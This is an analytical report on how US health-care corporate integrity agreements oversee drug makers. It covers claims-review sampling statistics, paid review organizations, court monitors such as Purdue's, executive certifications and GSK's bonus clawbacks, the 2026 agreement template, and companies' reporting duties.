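1. The reviewer drew 50 paid claims at random. The unit could also be something else, such as a patient's chart.
2. For each claim, the reviewer compared what the programme had paid with what it should have paid. If the company could not produce the paperwork, the whole payment counted as an overpayment, and the reviewer could not replace the claim with another.
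3. The reviewer added up the overpayments, subtracted any underpayments and divided the result by the total paid on the 50 claims.
4. If this net error rate was below 5%, the review was over. At 5% or more, the reviewer had to draw a larger sample and trace how the errors had arisen.

A sample of 50 is small. Suppose a share *p* of all the company's claims are wrong. The chance that 50 claims drawn at random are all correct is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible, set that chance at 5%:

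(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A reviewer who finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5.8% of the claims are wrong. Ruling out an error rate of 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 claims with no errors, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

The company did not need a clean sample to pass. If all claims are the same size and each is either correct or entirely wrong, two bad claims in 50 make an error rate of 4%, and the review ends. Three make 6%, which triggers the larger sample. The chance of passing then depends on the true error rate:

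| True share of claims that are wrong | Chance that the review ends after 50 claims |
|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

The test reliably detects serious billing problems, but a company with an error rate at the 5% trigger passes slightly more often than it fails.

Real claims vary in size and many are only partly wrong, so the true odds will differ. Subtracting underpayments from overpayments also helps the company. If the 50 claims are worth $5,000 and the reviewer finds $300 of overpayments and $100 of underpayments, the net rate is 4% and the company passes, although $400 of the billing was wrong.

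The larger sample had to be big enough to estimate the total overpayment to within 25%, at 90% confidence. Under the same simplifying assumptions, and with a large number of claims, that takes roughly 43 × (1 − *p*)/*p* claims, where *p* is the share of claims that are wrong. The reviewer needs about 170 claims if 20% are wrong, but about 680 if only 6% are, because rare errors are harder to measure. The inspector general's office recognised the problem and told companies that thought the number unreasonable to raise it with their staff monitor.

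These limits may be tolerable for routine billing mistakes, since a 4% error rate costs the programmes money but is not scandalous. But a few large kickbacks can matter more than hundreds of sloppy invoices. Suppose a drug maker makes 1,000 payments to doctors in a year, ten of which are bribes. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one bribe. If the bribery continues for five years, repeating the sample each year raises the chance to 92%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the bribe. A reviewer who started with the largest payments, or with the doctors who prescribe most, would probably find it sooner. However, a sample chosen by risk cannot be used to estimate the error rate across all payments.

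### The inspector general's own staff

The reviewers' reports go to a small office. When GAO published its findings in 2018, a team of eight (a manager, four lawyers, an analyst and two paralegals) oversaw most of the agreements, and other lawyers in the inspector general's office took some of the rest. With about 50 new agreements a year, most lasting five years, some 200 or more would have been in force at any time. If the team had handled them all, each member would have had at least 25.

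A staff monitor mostly reads reports and corresponds with the company. Under internal guidance, the monitor should review a company's first report within 30 days and each annual report within 60. The monitor also answers the company's questions and responds to its disclosures.

Staff monitors also visit some companies. GAO counted 211 site visits between July 2005 and July 2017, an average of 18 in a full year. Usually two officials visited for a day or a day and a half. They looked at training records and policies, met the compliance officer or board members, and sometimes toured the premises. The visits took place under 155 of the 652 agreements. About three-quarters had no visits by the time GAO obtained the data, though some of those agreements had only just begun.

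The office chose where to go mainly based on concerns about particular companies. It visited one company ten times, at six locations, and eventually excluded it. Visits also contributed to the record penalty against Kindred. According to the inspector general, the company's billing problems came to light through visits to its facilities and the claims reviews that its agreement required. The two kinds of oversight worked together as intended, since officials visited after the claims samples showed that the errors were continuing.

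A day on site is long enough to establish that a company has a compliance officer, trains its staff and keeps records, but not to work out whether a particular consultant earned a fee. The quality-of-care monitor at the dental chain made more than 90 visits, nearly half as many as the inspector general's own staff made under all their agreements in 12 years. The inspector general reserves such intensive oversight for cases where patients are at risk and does not normally require it in drug makers' marketing cases.

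### A reviewer paid by its subject

The company picks and pays the review organization, which may therefore go easy on it. The reviewer may want to keep the contract for all five years or get other consulting work later, and a reputation for severity would not help it win other clients. A reviewer at a drug maker must judge whether the company needed a seventh adviser on the same drug, or whether a speaker's fee was fair, and can favor the client each time without writing anything false.

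The market for this work is partly concentrated. In a supplement to its report, GAO found 173 review organizations on the 394 agreements. Of these, 115 appeared only once, while 14 appeared on more than five agreements each and accounted for nearly half of the total. Ernst & Young had 26 agreements, PricewaterhouseCoopers 23, FTI Consulting 22 and Navigant 19.

These figures can be read in two ways. A firm with 20 such contracts has a reputation to protect with the inspector general, which could reject it for the next contract, but it also depends on the companies and their lawyers to keep choosing it. A firm that does the job once has less at stake with either side and may know less about what a good review looks like.

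The inspector general addresses this problem with independence rules. The office can reject the company's choice of reviewer within 30 days of learning the firm's name. If it later doubts the firm's independence or the quality of its work, it can ask the company to replace the firm. The office has also published guidance on independence, based on GAO's standards for government auditors. Under that guidance, for example, a firm should not review a system it designed for the same client. Agreements also generally require the reviewer to certify its independence, and allow the inspector general to repeat a review at the company's expense if the office suspects the findings are wrong.

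These rules deal well with open conflicts of interest. They also limit discretion in claims reviews, where a missing file counts as an error whatever the reviewer thinks of the company's excuse. They do less to counter a reviewer's wish to keep its client. The inspector general will not tell companies which reviewers it considers best qualified. A company is free to look for the most lenient firm the office will accept, and a lenient report with complete paperwork gives the office little reason to pay for a second review.

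The best evidence that how reviewers are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, even at plants that were well over it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

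The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the new source of pay and how much from the repeat measurements. An international accounting firm reviewing a drug maker also has more to lose from a scandal than a small environmental laboratory does. But the arrangement that failed in Gujarat has the same basic structure as the inspector general's, and most of the fixes would be easy to copy. The inspector general already has the right to repeat a review. It could also assign the reviewers itself and pay them from a fund the companies contribute to, which would cost the companies no more than they pay now.

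### The court monitor at Purdue

Purdue Pharma filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over its opioids. In its first filings, it asked the court to bar it from promoting opioids. The judge suggested adding a monitor, and Purdue says it "immediately acceded". The court approved the order, known as the voluntary injunction, on November 6, 2019. The following February, Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa and US agriculture secretary, became the monitor and had to report to both the court and Purdue's board.

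The injunction bars the company from marketing its opioids, from lobbying and from tying anyone's pay to opioid sales, according to the New York State Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Compared with a corporate integrity agreement, this is a short list of flat prohibitions. A monitor can check whether a company employs lobbyists or pays bonuses on opioid sales much more easily than a reviewer can judge whether a consulting fee was fair.

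Vilsack filed four reports in about a year before returning as agriculture secretary. In each, he concluded that Purdue was continuing to make good-faith efforts to comply, according to a Purdue Pharma statement introducing his successor, former Montana governor Steve Bullock. The company said the monitor had "unfettered access" and would report every quarter.

A monitor of an opioid maker can test how the company handles suspicious orders, which may be a sign that pills are reaching the illegal market. According to Purdue Pharma's *Ethics & Compliance* page, the company's system holds unusual orders for analysis, and Purdue reports them to the Drug Enforcement Administration every week. If it cannot resolve its concerns about an order within seven days, it rejects the order. It also reports customers of its wholesalers whose purchases stand out and asks the wholesalers to investigate them.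 Purdue attributes the weekly reports to a federal law, the SUPPORT Act, so the monitor cannot take credit for them. But an outsider can easily check deadlines and logs of this kind.

The monitor of Mallinckrodt, another bankrupt opioid maker, has described the method in more detail. In the thirteenth compliance report, which Mallinckrodt (2025) published, the monitor refers to an audit plan that requests documents and data under every section of the company's injunction. Mallinckrodt must produce some items yearly, some quarterly or monthly, and some as soon as it reasonably can. The monitor therefore receives records throughout the year, whereas a review organization typically arrives once a year to draw a sample.

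Vilsack's monitoring differed most from an integrity agreement in who could read the results. He filed his reports with a court, where the states, creditors, journalists and families suing the company could see them and object. A review organization's findings go to the company and the inspector general, and outsiders rarely learn what they were. Publicity may also discourage leniency, because a monitor who publicly praises a company will be embarrassed if it turns out to have been breaking the rules. How public the reports are depends on the terms of the case. Mallinckrodt's monitor no longer files reports with the bankruptcy court, and readers must go to the company's website for them, although the court can still hear disputes that the states bring.

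Purdue is nevertheless a poor test of whether a monitor can restrain a drug maker that wants to sell more. The company had dismissed its opioid sales force and stopped sending representatives to promote opioids to doctors in early 2018, two years before Vilsack started. It had proposed the injunction itself. It needed the goodwill of the court and the states to leave bankruptcy, and a single violation could have wrecked a settlement worth billions of dollars. One would expect favourable reports in these conditions whether or not the monitor had any influence.

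The incentive to misbehave has since shrunk further. In November 2025 the court approved a plan under which the company's income beyond its operating costs goes mainly to repairing the damage from opioids, through state and local governments. According to 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Announces* (2026), a successor, Knoa Pharma, took over the business in May 2026, with a board of trustees drawn from public health, drug policy and philanthropy. The injunction still applies and Bullock is still the monitor. By May 2026 the monitoring had lasted more than six years, longer than the usual term of an integrity agreement. Purdue's conduct under its 2007 corporate integrity agreement, when it still had a large sales force, is a harder test of outside review.

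### The Justice Department's policy on monitors

Prosecutors can also require a monitor when they settle a criminal case with a company, and their willingness to do so has changed with each administration. In October 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, withdrew earlier guidance that treated monitors as the exception. On May 12, 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, narrowed the use of monitors again in his *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*.

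Galeotti told prosecutors to weigh four things before they require a monitor:

- how likely the company is to repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests;
- whether another government body already oversees it effectively;
- how good its compliance programme and culture are at the time of the settlement;
- whether its controls are mature enough for it to test and update them itself.

A monitor's expected benefit must outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. When prosecutors require a monitor, they must cap hourly rates, approve a budget and meet with the monitor and the company at least twice a year. Companies had long complained that monitors ran up large bills and widened their inquiries, and a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding work. Review organizations raise the opposite concern, that they may do too little, because their clients can replace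 them with someone less thorough.

The department has also cut back monitoring that was already in place or planned. Earlier in 2025 it ended the monitoring of Glencore early. The commodity trader had accepted monitors when it pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor in a case over its statements to regulators about the 737 MAX, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. The agreement that replaced it in May 2025 did not require a guilty plea, and Boeing would hire its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November but criticised the agreement for failing to hold the company to account.

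The memorandum binds the Criminal Division but not the inspector general or bankruptcy courts. It may make integrity agreements more important, because a drug maker that signs one can argue that the inspector general already oversees it and that it doesn't need a Criminal Division monitor too. If that argument succeeds, the company's main outside checks would be a review organization it chose itself and a staff monitor who also watches many other companies.

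## Certification by directors and executives

Many integrity agreements require a drug maker's executives and directors to sign yearly statements about compliance. This makes use of the fact that executives are at the company every day and can order any employee to explain a payment, while a review organization usually tests a sample of transactions once a year.

Duties for directors and senior employees appear mainly in agreements with larger companies. In GAO's sample, 18 of the 23 full corporate agreements gave the board specific responsibilities, and 12 required certain senior employees to certify compliance each year. None of the nine shorter agreements for small practices and businesses included either requirement. GAO cautions that findings from its sample cannot be generalised, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

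In June 2012, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, signed an agreement that sets out the duties in detail and adds rules on pay. The agreement was part of a $3 billion settlement and ran through 2017. As The Pink Sheet's *GSK’s DoJ Settlement Requires Execs To Forfeit Bonuses If Misconduct Occurs* (2012) reports, GSK pleaded guilty to promoting the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin for unapproved uses and to withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA.

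### What the signers state

Under HHS-OIG's agreement with GSK, the board of the British parent company, or a committee of it, had to meet at least quarterly to review the compliance programme. Once a year, every member had to sign a resolution stating that the board had made a reasonable inquiry into how the programme was working, including how well the compliance staff were doing their jobs. The resolution also had to state that, to the best of the board's knowledge, the programme was effective in meeting the rules of the health programmes, the FDA and the agreement.

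The heads of the business signed a different statement. They included the president of the US company and the heads of its commercial units, research, vaccines and medical affairs. GSK had to add other managers until every unit involved in promoting or selling its drugs had a signer. Each of them stated that:

- they had received training on the compliance rules for their department and understood them;
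- their job included making sure that the department complied;
- they had taken steps to promote compliance;
- to the best of their knowledge, and apart from any exceptions they listed, the department was complying with all the applicable rules;
- they understood that the United States would rely on the statement.

Executives who could not sign had to explain why in writing and say what they were doing about the problem. An executive with doubts could therefore disclose them without breaching the agreement. The board had the same option.

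The directors certified that the compliance programme was effective, while the executives made the stronger claim that their departments were complying with all the rules. A programme can be effective even if a sales representative somewhere breaks a rule, but that representative's department is not fully compliant. Few people could honestly sign the executives' statement about a large sales force without the words "to the best of my knowledge". Those words also weaken it, because an executive who has asked no questions may know of no violations. The directors had to state that they had made a reasonable inquiry, but the executives' statement contained no such phrase.

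The compliance officer signed a third statement, which went with the annual report. It said that the officer had made a reasonable inquiry and believed the report to be accurate. It also said that lawyers had checked the company's policies, standard contracts and training materials.

GSK's plea agreement also required its directors and US president to review the compliance programme's effectiveness every year and report directly to the Justice Department, according to *GSK $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion in Scope* (2012) by the law firm Debevoise. The firm found the department's direct role in overseeing compliance troubling.

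### What a false statement costs

GSK's agreement set a stipulated penalty of $5,000 for each false certification. Officials told GAO that the inspector general's office raised the penalty to $50,000 in new agreements around 2012 or 2013 to show how seriously it took certifications. It was the only stipulated penalty the office had changed in many years.

The company, not the signer, pays the penalty for a false certification, and even the higher amount of $50,000 is small for a drug maker. If 15 executives signed every year for five years and all 75 certifications were false, the company would owe $375,000 at $5,000 each, or $3.75 million at $50,000 each. The larger total is about 0.1% of what GSK paid to settle.

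Exclusion is the larger threat, but GSK's agreement applied it unevenly. The board's failure to issue its resolution would have been a material breach. A false certification was not on the list of material breaches, although the inspector general could have treated it as a "flagrant violation". Newer wording, as in HHS-OIG's agreement with Family Health Care Associates, a group of Kentucky clinics, makes any false certification or false statement to the office a material breach. Each breach can bring up to five years of exclusion.

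The signer's personal risk comes from criminal law. According to Bentivoglio (2016), in *Examining Recent Corporate Integrity Agreement Trends*, the certifications mention that the United States relies on them because this wording could let prosecutors charge someone who knowingly signs a false one with the federal crime of making a false statement to the government. Bentivoglio's example is the agreement with Tuomey Healthcare System, a hospital company, where everyone at the level of vice president or above had to sign.

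The government has sued at least one person over a certification they signed. In *United States v. Sulzbach*, a civil case filed in 2007, the Justice Department alleged that a lawyer who had run the compliance programme at the hospital chain Tenet falsely certified in the 1990s that the company was obeying its integrity agreement. A judge ended the case in 2010 because the government had sued too late, so no court decided whether the certifications were false.

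GAO found that the inspector general had sent only five noncompliance letters citing a false certification across the 652 agreements it studied. As with penalties in general, the low count does not mean that breaches were rare. To prove a certification false, the office must find the violation and then show that the signer knew about it.

### Taking back executives' pay

GSK's agreement also required the company to set up a programme under which an executive involved in significant misconduct could lose up to three years of performance pay (annual bonuses and long-term share awards). The programme covered the parent company's top executive team and senior vice presidents and vice presidents in the United States.

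Executives could lose three years of bonuses for their own significant misconduct, or for significant misconduct by their staff if it was more than an isolated incident and the executive knew or should have known about it. The second condition covers more than the certifications do, because an executive who asked no questions could truthfully sign "to the best of my knowledge" and still lose the bonuses for something a competent manager would have noticed.

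The programme worked as follows:

1. GSK held back part of each bonus for three years: 25% for the top team and 10% for the other executives. It matched the deferred money dollar for dollar, and the executive could lose both halves.
2. GSK could demand repayment of the rest of the bonus for three years after paying it, even if the executive had left.
3. When the company discovered possible misconduct, or a federal agency notified it in writing, a committee of senior executives had 30 days to open a case and normally another 90 to decide it. For members of the top team, the board had to ratify the decision.
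4. If an executive refused to repay, GSK had to sue unless it had good cause not to, such as the executive's inability to pay.

The deferral is probably the most practical part, because it is much easier for a company to keep money than to recover a bonus from someone who has spent it. If a member of the top team had a $500,000 bonus, the company would hold back $125,000 and add another $125,000, so it would already be holding $250,000.

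The programme had two serious weaknesses. First, GSK decided, "in its sole discretion", whether a triggering event had occurred and how much to take back. A federal agency could make the company consider a case but could not dictate the result. Second, the committee's members were senior executives judging their colleagues.

The second was timing, because the new repayment terms applied only from the 2013 bonus year and so could not recover bonuses that executives had earned from the conduct in the settlement. The three-year limit is also short compared with how long fraud can stay hidden. Veloxis began paying its kickbacks in 2016. Under GSK's terms, a bonus paid in early 2017 could not have been recovered after early 2020, months before the whistleblower sued. GSK could extend the period by up to three years, but only if it suspected misconduct before the limit ran out.

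Each year, GSK had to report every triggering event and every decision on recovery to its board and the inspector general. The agreement did not require it to publish those reports, so outsiders could not use them to learn whether any executive had repaid anything. The clause's effect on conduct is therefore hard to judge, though the clause might have made executives more careful even if GSK never used it.

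The inspector general did not make the pay-recovery clause standard. By January 2016, according to Bentivoglio, only GSK and Par Pharmaceutical had one. The Pink Sheet reports that an agreement with the drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen over repackaged cancer drugs also required the company to recover executives' performance pay after misconduct.

### Separating sales staff's pay from sales

Under the agreement's other pay rule, GSK could not reward or punish sales representatives for the volume of sales in their own territories, or their direct managers for the volume in their districts. It had to judge representatives on their business skills, their dealings with customers and their scientific knowledge of the drugs.

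A representative whose bonus rises with each prescription has a reason to promote a drug for any use a doctor will consider, including unapproved ones. GSK's rule removed most of that reward, a different approach from checking afterwards what the representative said. Some of the reward remained because the clause still allowed GSK to base pay on sales across an area larger than one territory or district.

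GSK had introduced this policy before it signed the agreement. A spokesman told Compliance Week, a trade publication, that the company made the change voluntarily in July 2010. The inspector general's chief counsel, Greg Demske, told the trade magazine PharmExec that GSK developed the policy in response to the investigation and to information the government had shown it. Both accounts can be true, since a company under investigation has good reason to make reforms before it is required to.

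The agreement barred GSK from dropping the policy before the end of 2017 without the inspector general's consent. In 2019, after the agreement had ended, GSK brought back individual sales targets for some of its representatives. A policy that limits sales can put a company at a disadvantage against rivals without one, so the company may well drop it once the contract requiring it ends.

Demske said both pay rules were meant to change individuals' financial incentives, so that executives would think about the money at risk as well as the profits. Erika Kelton, a lawyer for two of the GSK whistleblowers, told Compliance Week that the approach was "really promising" as a deterrent because bonuses make up so much of senior pay in the industry. Neither offered evidence of results, since in 2012 it was too early to have any.

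### The 2026 template

On April 30, 2026, the inspector general's office presented a new template for its agreements at a compliance conference. The example was an agreement signed on March 2 with Kinex Medical Company, a Wisconsin firm that sells knee, shoulder and hip braces. Kinex had paid $6,925,000 to settle a whistleblower case, according to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Kinex Medical Company, LLC*. The Department of Justice's *Waukesha Medical Equipment Company Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes allegations that Kinex persuaded patients to accept braces that neither the patients nor their doctors thought necessary, partly by waiving the patients' share of the cost.

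The template gives the compliance officer more independence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG’s New CIA Template* (2026), the officer must report directly to the chief executive or the board and have enough standing to deal with other senior leaders as an equal. The officer may not run or report to the legal or finance departments, give legal or financial advice, or be responsible for billing or contracting. GSK's compliance officer was already barred from reporting to the general counsel or the finance chief, but reported to another executive who reported to the chief executive.

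These rules matter for certification because directors rely heavily on what the compliance officer tells them. A company's lawyers have a duty to defend it, and its billing managers may have made the errors that the officer needs to report. If either group controls the compliance officer, the board may sign its resolution without hearing about compliance problems.

The template therefore also changes how the board gets its information. It requires at least one independent director, who cannot be an owner, employee or executive. HHS-OIG's 2017 agreement with the heart-monitoring company Medi-Lynx already called for non-executive directors. Arnold & Porter thinks the independence requirement mainly affects private companies, including those owned by private equity firms, where insiders may hold every board seat.

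Arnold & Porter and Hall Render's *OIG’s New CIA Template Enhances Compliance Obligations for Health Care Organizations* (2026) both say that the board must meet the compliance officer privately at least once a quarter, without managers, company lawyers or other employees. The Family Health Care agreement, which has much the same provisions, requires quarterly reviews but mentions a private session only as an example of how the board might conduct one. The kidney-care company DaVita accepted a firmer rule in 2014, which according to Bentivoglio required its board's compliance committee to hold part of each quarterly meeting in private with the compliance officer.

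Rules on boards may achieve little at a small company. Family Health Care has no board, so under its agreement with HHS-OIG, its owners carry out the duties of a board. The requirement for an independent director will apply only if the company creates a board.

#### The board compliance expert

Every new agreement must now provide for a board compliance expert, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026). This is an outside adviser whom the board hires to judge whether the compliance programme as a whole works. The Family Health Care agreement gives the steps:

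1. The board hires the expert within 90 days. The expert must have no relationship with the company that would make a reasonable person doubt their objectivity.
2. The expert reviews the programme and writes a report in the first year and again in the fourth. The inspector general can change the timing or ask for an extra review.
3. The board replies in writing, with a plan for acting on each recommendation.
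4. The company sends the report and the reply to the inspector general with its annual report.

The written reply is the most useful step. Directors who have received a list of faults cannot easily sign a resolution calling the programme effective unless they have dealt with those faults, because the inspector general can compare both documents.

The expert has the same conflict of interest as a review organization, but the clause gives the inspector general no express right to reject the board's choice. The reviews are less frequent than in some earlier agreements, such as Millennium Health's 2015 agreement, which required an expert to review the company's programme every year.

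#### Generative AI

The template also contains the generative AI disclosure rule that Veloxis accepted, which requires a company that used such tools to explain how it used them. The rule is presumably meant to stop executives from certifying AI-written reports that nobody has checked. It governs how health care companies use AI tools and places no duties on the companies that develop them.

### Whether signing changes conduct

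In theory, certification works by making executives afraid to sign without evidence. Suppose the head of sales at a company like Veloxis must certify that the department follows the rules on consultants. A false statement could lead to prosecution, so the head of sales asks the regional managers to confirm in writing that each consultant did the work. The managers ask their staff for the finished reports. An employee who has been approving inflated invoices must either admit it or lie to a manager in writing. The option to list exceptions helps because an executive who hears bad news can disclose it and still sign.

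But the same process may produce nothing but paperwork. The employee confirms that everything is in order, the manager relies on the employee, and the executive relies on the manager. The executive then has a file of signed assurances to show a prosecutor, even though nobody has looked at a consultant's report. An executive who fears what an inquiry might find may even be safer if they don't inquire.

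The inspector general's experience partly supports the second view. It gave up its certification-only agreements because officials found the certifications hard to verify. It also accused the children's dental chain of submitting false certifications while an outside monitor was regularly visiting the clinics.

However, Demske told PharmExec in 2012 that the office had seen very few breaches by major drug companies, which put a lot of resources into complying. This is the view of the official whose office negotiates the agreements, and it concerns compliance as a whole, so it cannot show what the signatures contributed.

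HHS-OIG can enforce oversight duties most easily when they leave a dated record, because it is far easier for an outsider to check whether a meeting took place than whether the directors asked good questions at it. In 2018 a home health company, Pediatric Services of America, paid $22,500 because its compliance officer had not reported to the board in one quarter of 2017 and its compliance committee had not met every quarter that year, according to the office.

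The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, applied executive certification much more widely. The chief executive and finance chief of every company with publicly traded shares must certify its quarterly and annual financial reports. Someone who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act also introduced stricter oversight of auditors and new rules on internal controls, so any improvement in company accounts after 2002 would not by itself show that certification worked.

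Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a state judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Certification had not prevented the fraud, and prosecutors still had to prove what Scrushy knew.

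Recent integrity agreements make it harder for signers to claim ignorance, because they require more evidence to support a certification. Medi-Lynx's directors had to send the inspector general a description of the documents they had reviewed. Family Health Care must hand over, on request, whatever the people acting as its board relied on. Its certifying managers must base their statements on sources such as departmental data and conversations with staff. An investigator who later finds a kickback can check whether the signer saw the warning signs or never looked at the records that contained them.

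## Reporting duties and whistleblowers

The company sends the certifications signed by its directors and executives to the inspector general with its annual report. The annual report is one of several the company must file, some on fixed dates and others within 30 days of an event. But the government learned of most of the offences that led to the agreements through lawsuits by insiders.

### The reporting calendar

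HHS-OIG's 2026 agreement with Veloxis sets these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation report | 120 days after the agreement takes effect | Names of the compliance officer, committee and directors; policies; training plan; details of the outside reviewer |
| Annual report | 60 days after the end of each year | The reviewer's findings and the company's reply; certifications; results of internal audits; a summary of staff complaints |
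| Reportable event | 30 days after the company determines that one exists | What happened and when, the root cause, who was involved, which laws it probably broke, what the company has done about it |
| Government investigation or legal proceeding over alleged crime or fraud | 30 days after the company receives notice | The allegation, the agency and the status of the case |
| Correspondence with the FDA about improper promotion | 30 days after the date of the letter | A copy |

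The company must send another written notice within 30 days after an investigation or an FDA matter ends. It can ask for more time on any report if the request arrives at least a day before the deadline.

The duty to report correspondence with the FDA is specific to drug makers, and GAO found it in both of the drug-maker agreements it examined. It covers letters in either direction, so the inspector general sees an FDA warning even if the FDA does not pass it on. A company would also be foolish to hide such a letter, because the FDA has a copy, whereas a reportable event may be known only to the company.

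One weakness of the 30-day deadline for reportable events is that it starts only when the company determines that an event exists, and the agreement sets no limit on how long the company may take to decide. The inspector general can spot stalling by comparing the date of a staff complaint with the date of the report that followed, because Veloxis must log every complaint within three days of receiving it and show the log on request.

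HHS-OIG records that eClinicalWorks, which makes medical-records software, paid a $132,500 penalty in July 2018 for failing to report patient-safety issues on time. Its agreement counted such issues as reportable events, which shows that the office can adapt the definition to the product.

### The reasonable person test

Most of these duties leave little room for judgment, but a company often has to decide whether something is a reportable event. Veloxis must report four kinds:

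- a probable violation of the laws governing federal health programmes, if it could bring criminal penalties, civil fines or exclusion;
- a probable violation of the FDA's marketing rules, unless the company has already reported it as FDA correspondence;
- the employment of an excluded person;
- a bankruptcy filing.

GAO notes that agreements usually include substantial overpayments too, which matter less for a company that does not bill Medicare.

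A violation counts as probable if "a reasonable person would consider" it so. A company therefore cannot stay silent merely because its managers sincerely thought the conduct was legal, and it cannot wait for proof. A bare suspicion is not enough, but the agreement sets no threshold for how likely a violation must be to count as probable.

HHS-OIG's *CIA Reportable Event Settlements* includes a borderline case. Envision Healthcare, which supplied doctors to hospitals, gave about 500 hospital executives a Google Home Mini, a voice-controlled speaker, printed with Envision's name. It disclosed the gifts under its agreement and in April 2020 paid $50,250, or about $100 a speaker.

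Envision gave the speakers to hospital executives, who can influence which firm staffs their hospital. The speakers had some value, and the Anti-Kickback Statute sets no minimum, so whether they were kickbacks depends on Envision's purpose, which is harder to judge. A company could argue that a cheap branded gadget is advertising, like a mug, and that no executive would change a staffing contract for one. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a violation is probable or only possible, and the settlement does not resolve the question because no court ruled on it.

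The penalties encourage companies to report, because hiding a reportable event is a material breach and puts the company at risk of exclusion from federal health care programmes.

Companies are more tempted to stay silent about serious offences. In 2017 two subsidiaries of the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo paid $1,237,100 after their parent disclosed payments and services they had given a doctor and her practice in connection with a pilot programme for treating anaemia. If hiding a similar matter would cost a company $10 million once the government found out, silence would on average cost less than disclosure as long as the chance of discovery was below about 12%. An employee who might go to the government raises that chance, so the reporting duty works better when insiders have a reason to talk.

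Between March 2013 and April 2020 the office listed 28 settlements over reportable events. Half were for employing or contracting with excluded people, seven were for payments or favours to sources of business, and the other seven were mostly for improper billing. Only the Daiichi Sankyo case involved a drug maker. The mix of cases probably reflects what companies can easily detect more than what they most often do wrong. A company can find an excluded employee by checking its staff against a public list, which Veloxis must do every month, but it has to investigate to find a bribe.

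### Who reads the reports and what the public can see

The reports go to a monitor on the inspector general's staff, and the public sees much less. The inspector general publishes the agreements themselves, its penalties and breach notices, and the reportable events that end in a settlement. The office last updated its list of these events on November 13, 2026. It does not routinely publish annual reports, reviewers' findings or complaint logs. The list also omits events that companies reported without having to pay, so it doesn't show how many events they disclosed in total.

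Anyone can ask for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with certain exceptions. Under the Veloxis agreement, the company marks whatever it considers a trade secret or confidential commercial information, but it must not mark material that does not qualify. Before releasing a marked passage, the office must make a reasonable effort to tell the company, which can then object.

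Some secrecy is justified. A report on a reportable event names the employees who the company believes were involved, often before any court has heard the case. Companies may also describe their failings more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read the reports. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the office overlooked a pattern or treated one company more gently than another. GAO did its study partly because of concerns that the public knew little about how the office ran the agreements. The office could address some of those concerns by publishing yearly counts of reportable events by type, without names.

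### Late reports and false reports

The inspector general's office uses a simple list to track late filing, which officials told GAO is the most common breach. Every two weeks, one official reviews the companies whose reports are more than 14 days overdue and consults the staff who monitor them.

The office can identify a late report by checking the due date, but identifying a false one requires information that the company left out. That information has to come from a reviewer, a site visit, another agency or an insider. Late filing is therefore the most common breach the office detects, but it could be far from the most common overall.

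A late annual report can still be a useful warning. A company that cannot assemble one may not have a working compliance programme, and some of the businesses that the Office of Inspector General excluded from federal health programmes had first failed to file. But a large drug maker with a compliance department will probably file on time whether or not its sales staff are paying kickbacks.

### How the government learned of the original offences

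In GAO's study, 31 of the 37 agreements with drug makers (84%) followed whistleblower suits, compared with about half of the agreements with all other companies. Whistleblower cases accounted for $16.1 billion of the $19.2 billion in settlements that accompanied the agreements, and four drug-company cases made up a third of that $16.1 billion.

The difference between drug makers and the rest makes sense because of where the evidence is. A hospital that bills for services it never provided sends the evidence to Medicare, where an auditor can look for odd patterns. When a drug maker bribes a doctor, the claim for the drug comes from the pharmacy and looks like any other. The evidence is in the drug maker's emails, contracts and sales meetings.

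In *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011) examined 41 whistleblower complaints from 18 cases that the Justice Department had joined between 1996 and 2010. All the complaints concerned the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were sales or accounting managers, and five were doctors outside the companies.

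Twenty-five of the 41 complaints described efforts to hide the marketing of unapproved uses. In 16, company lawyers had warned staff against this marketing, but employees generally saw the warnings as a way for the company to deny responsibility later. In 12, managers directly ordered staff to conceal the marketing, for example by removing every mention of it from internal reports. One whistleblower said the company put "do not detail" labels on papers about unapproved uses, meaning that representatives should not use them with doctors, but designed the labels to come off easily.

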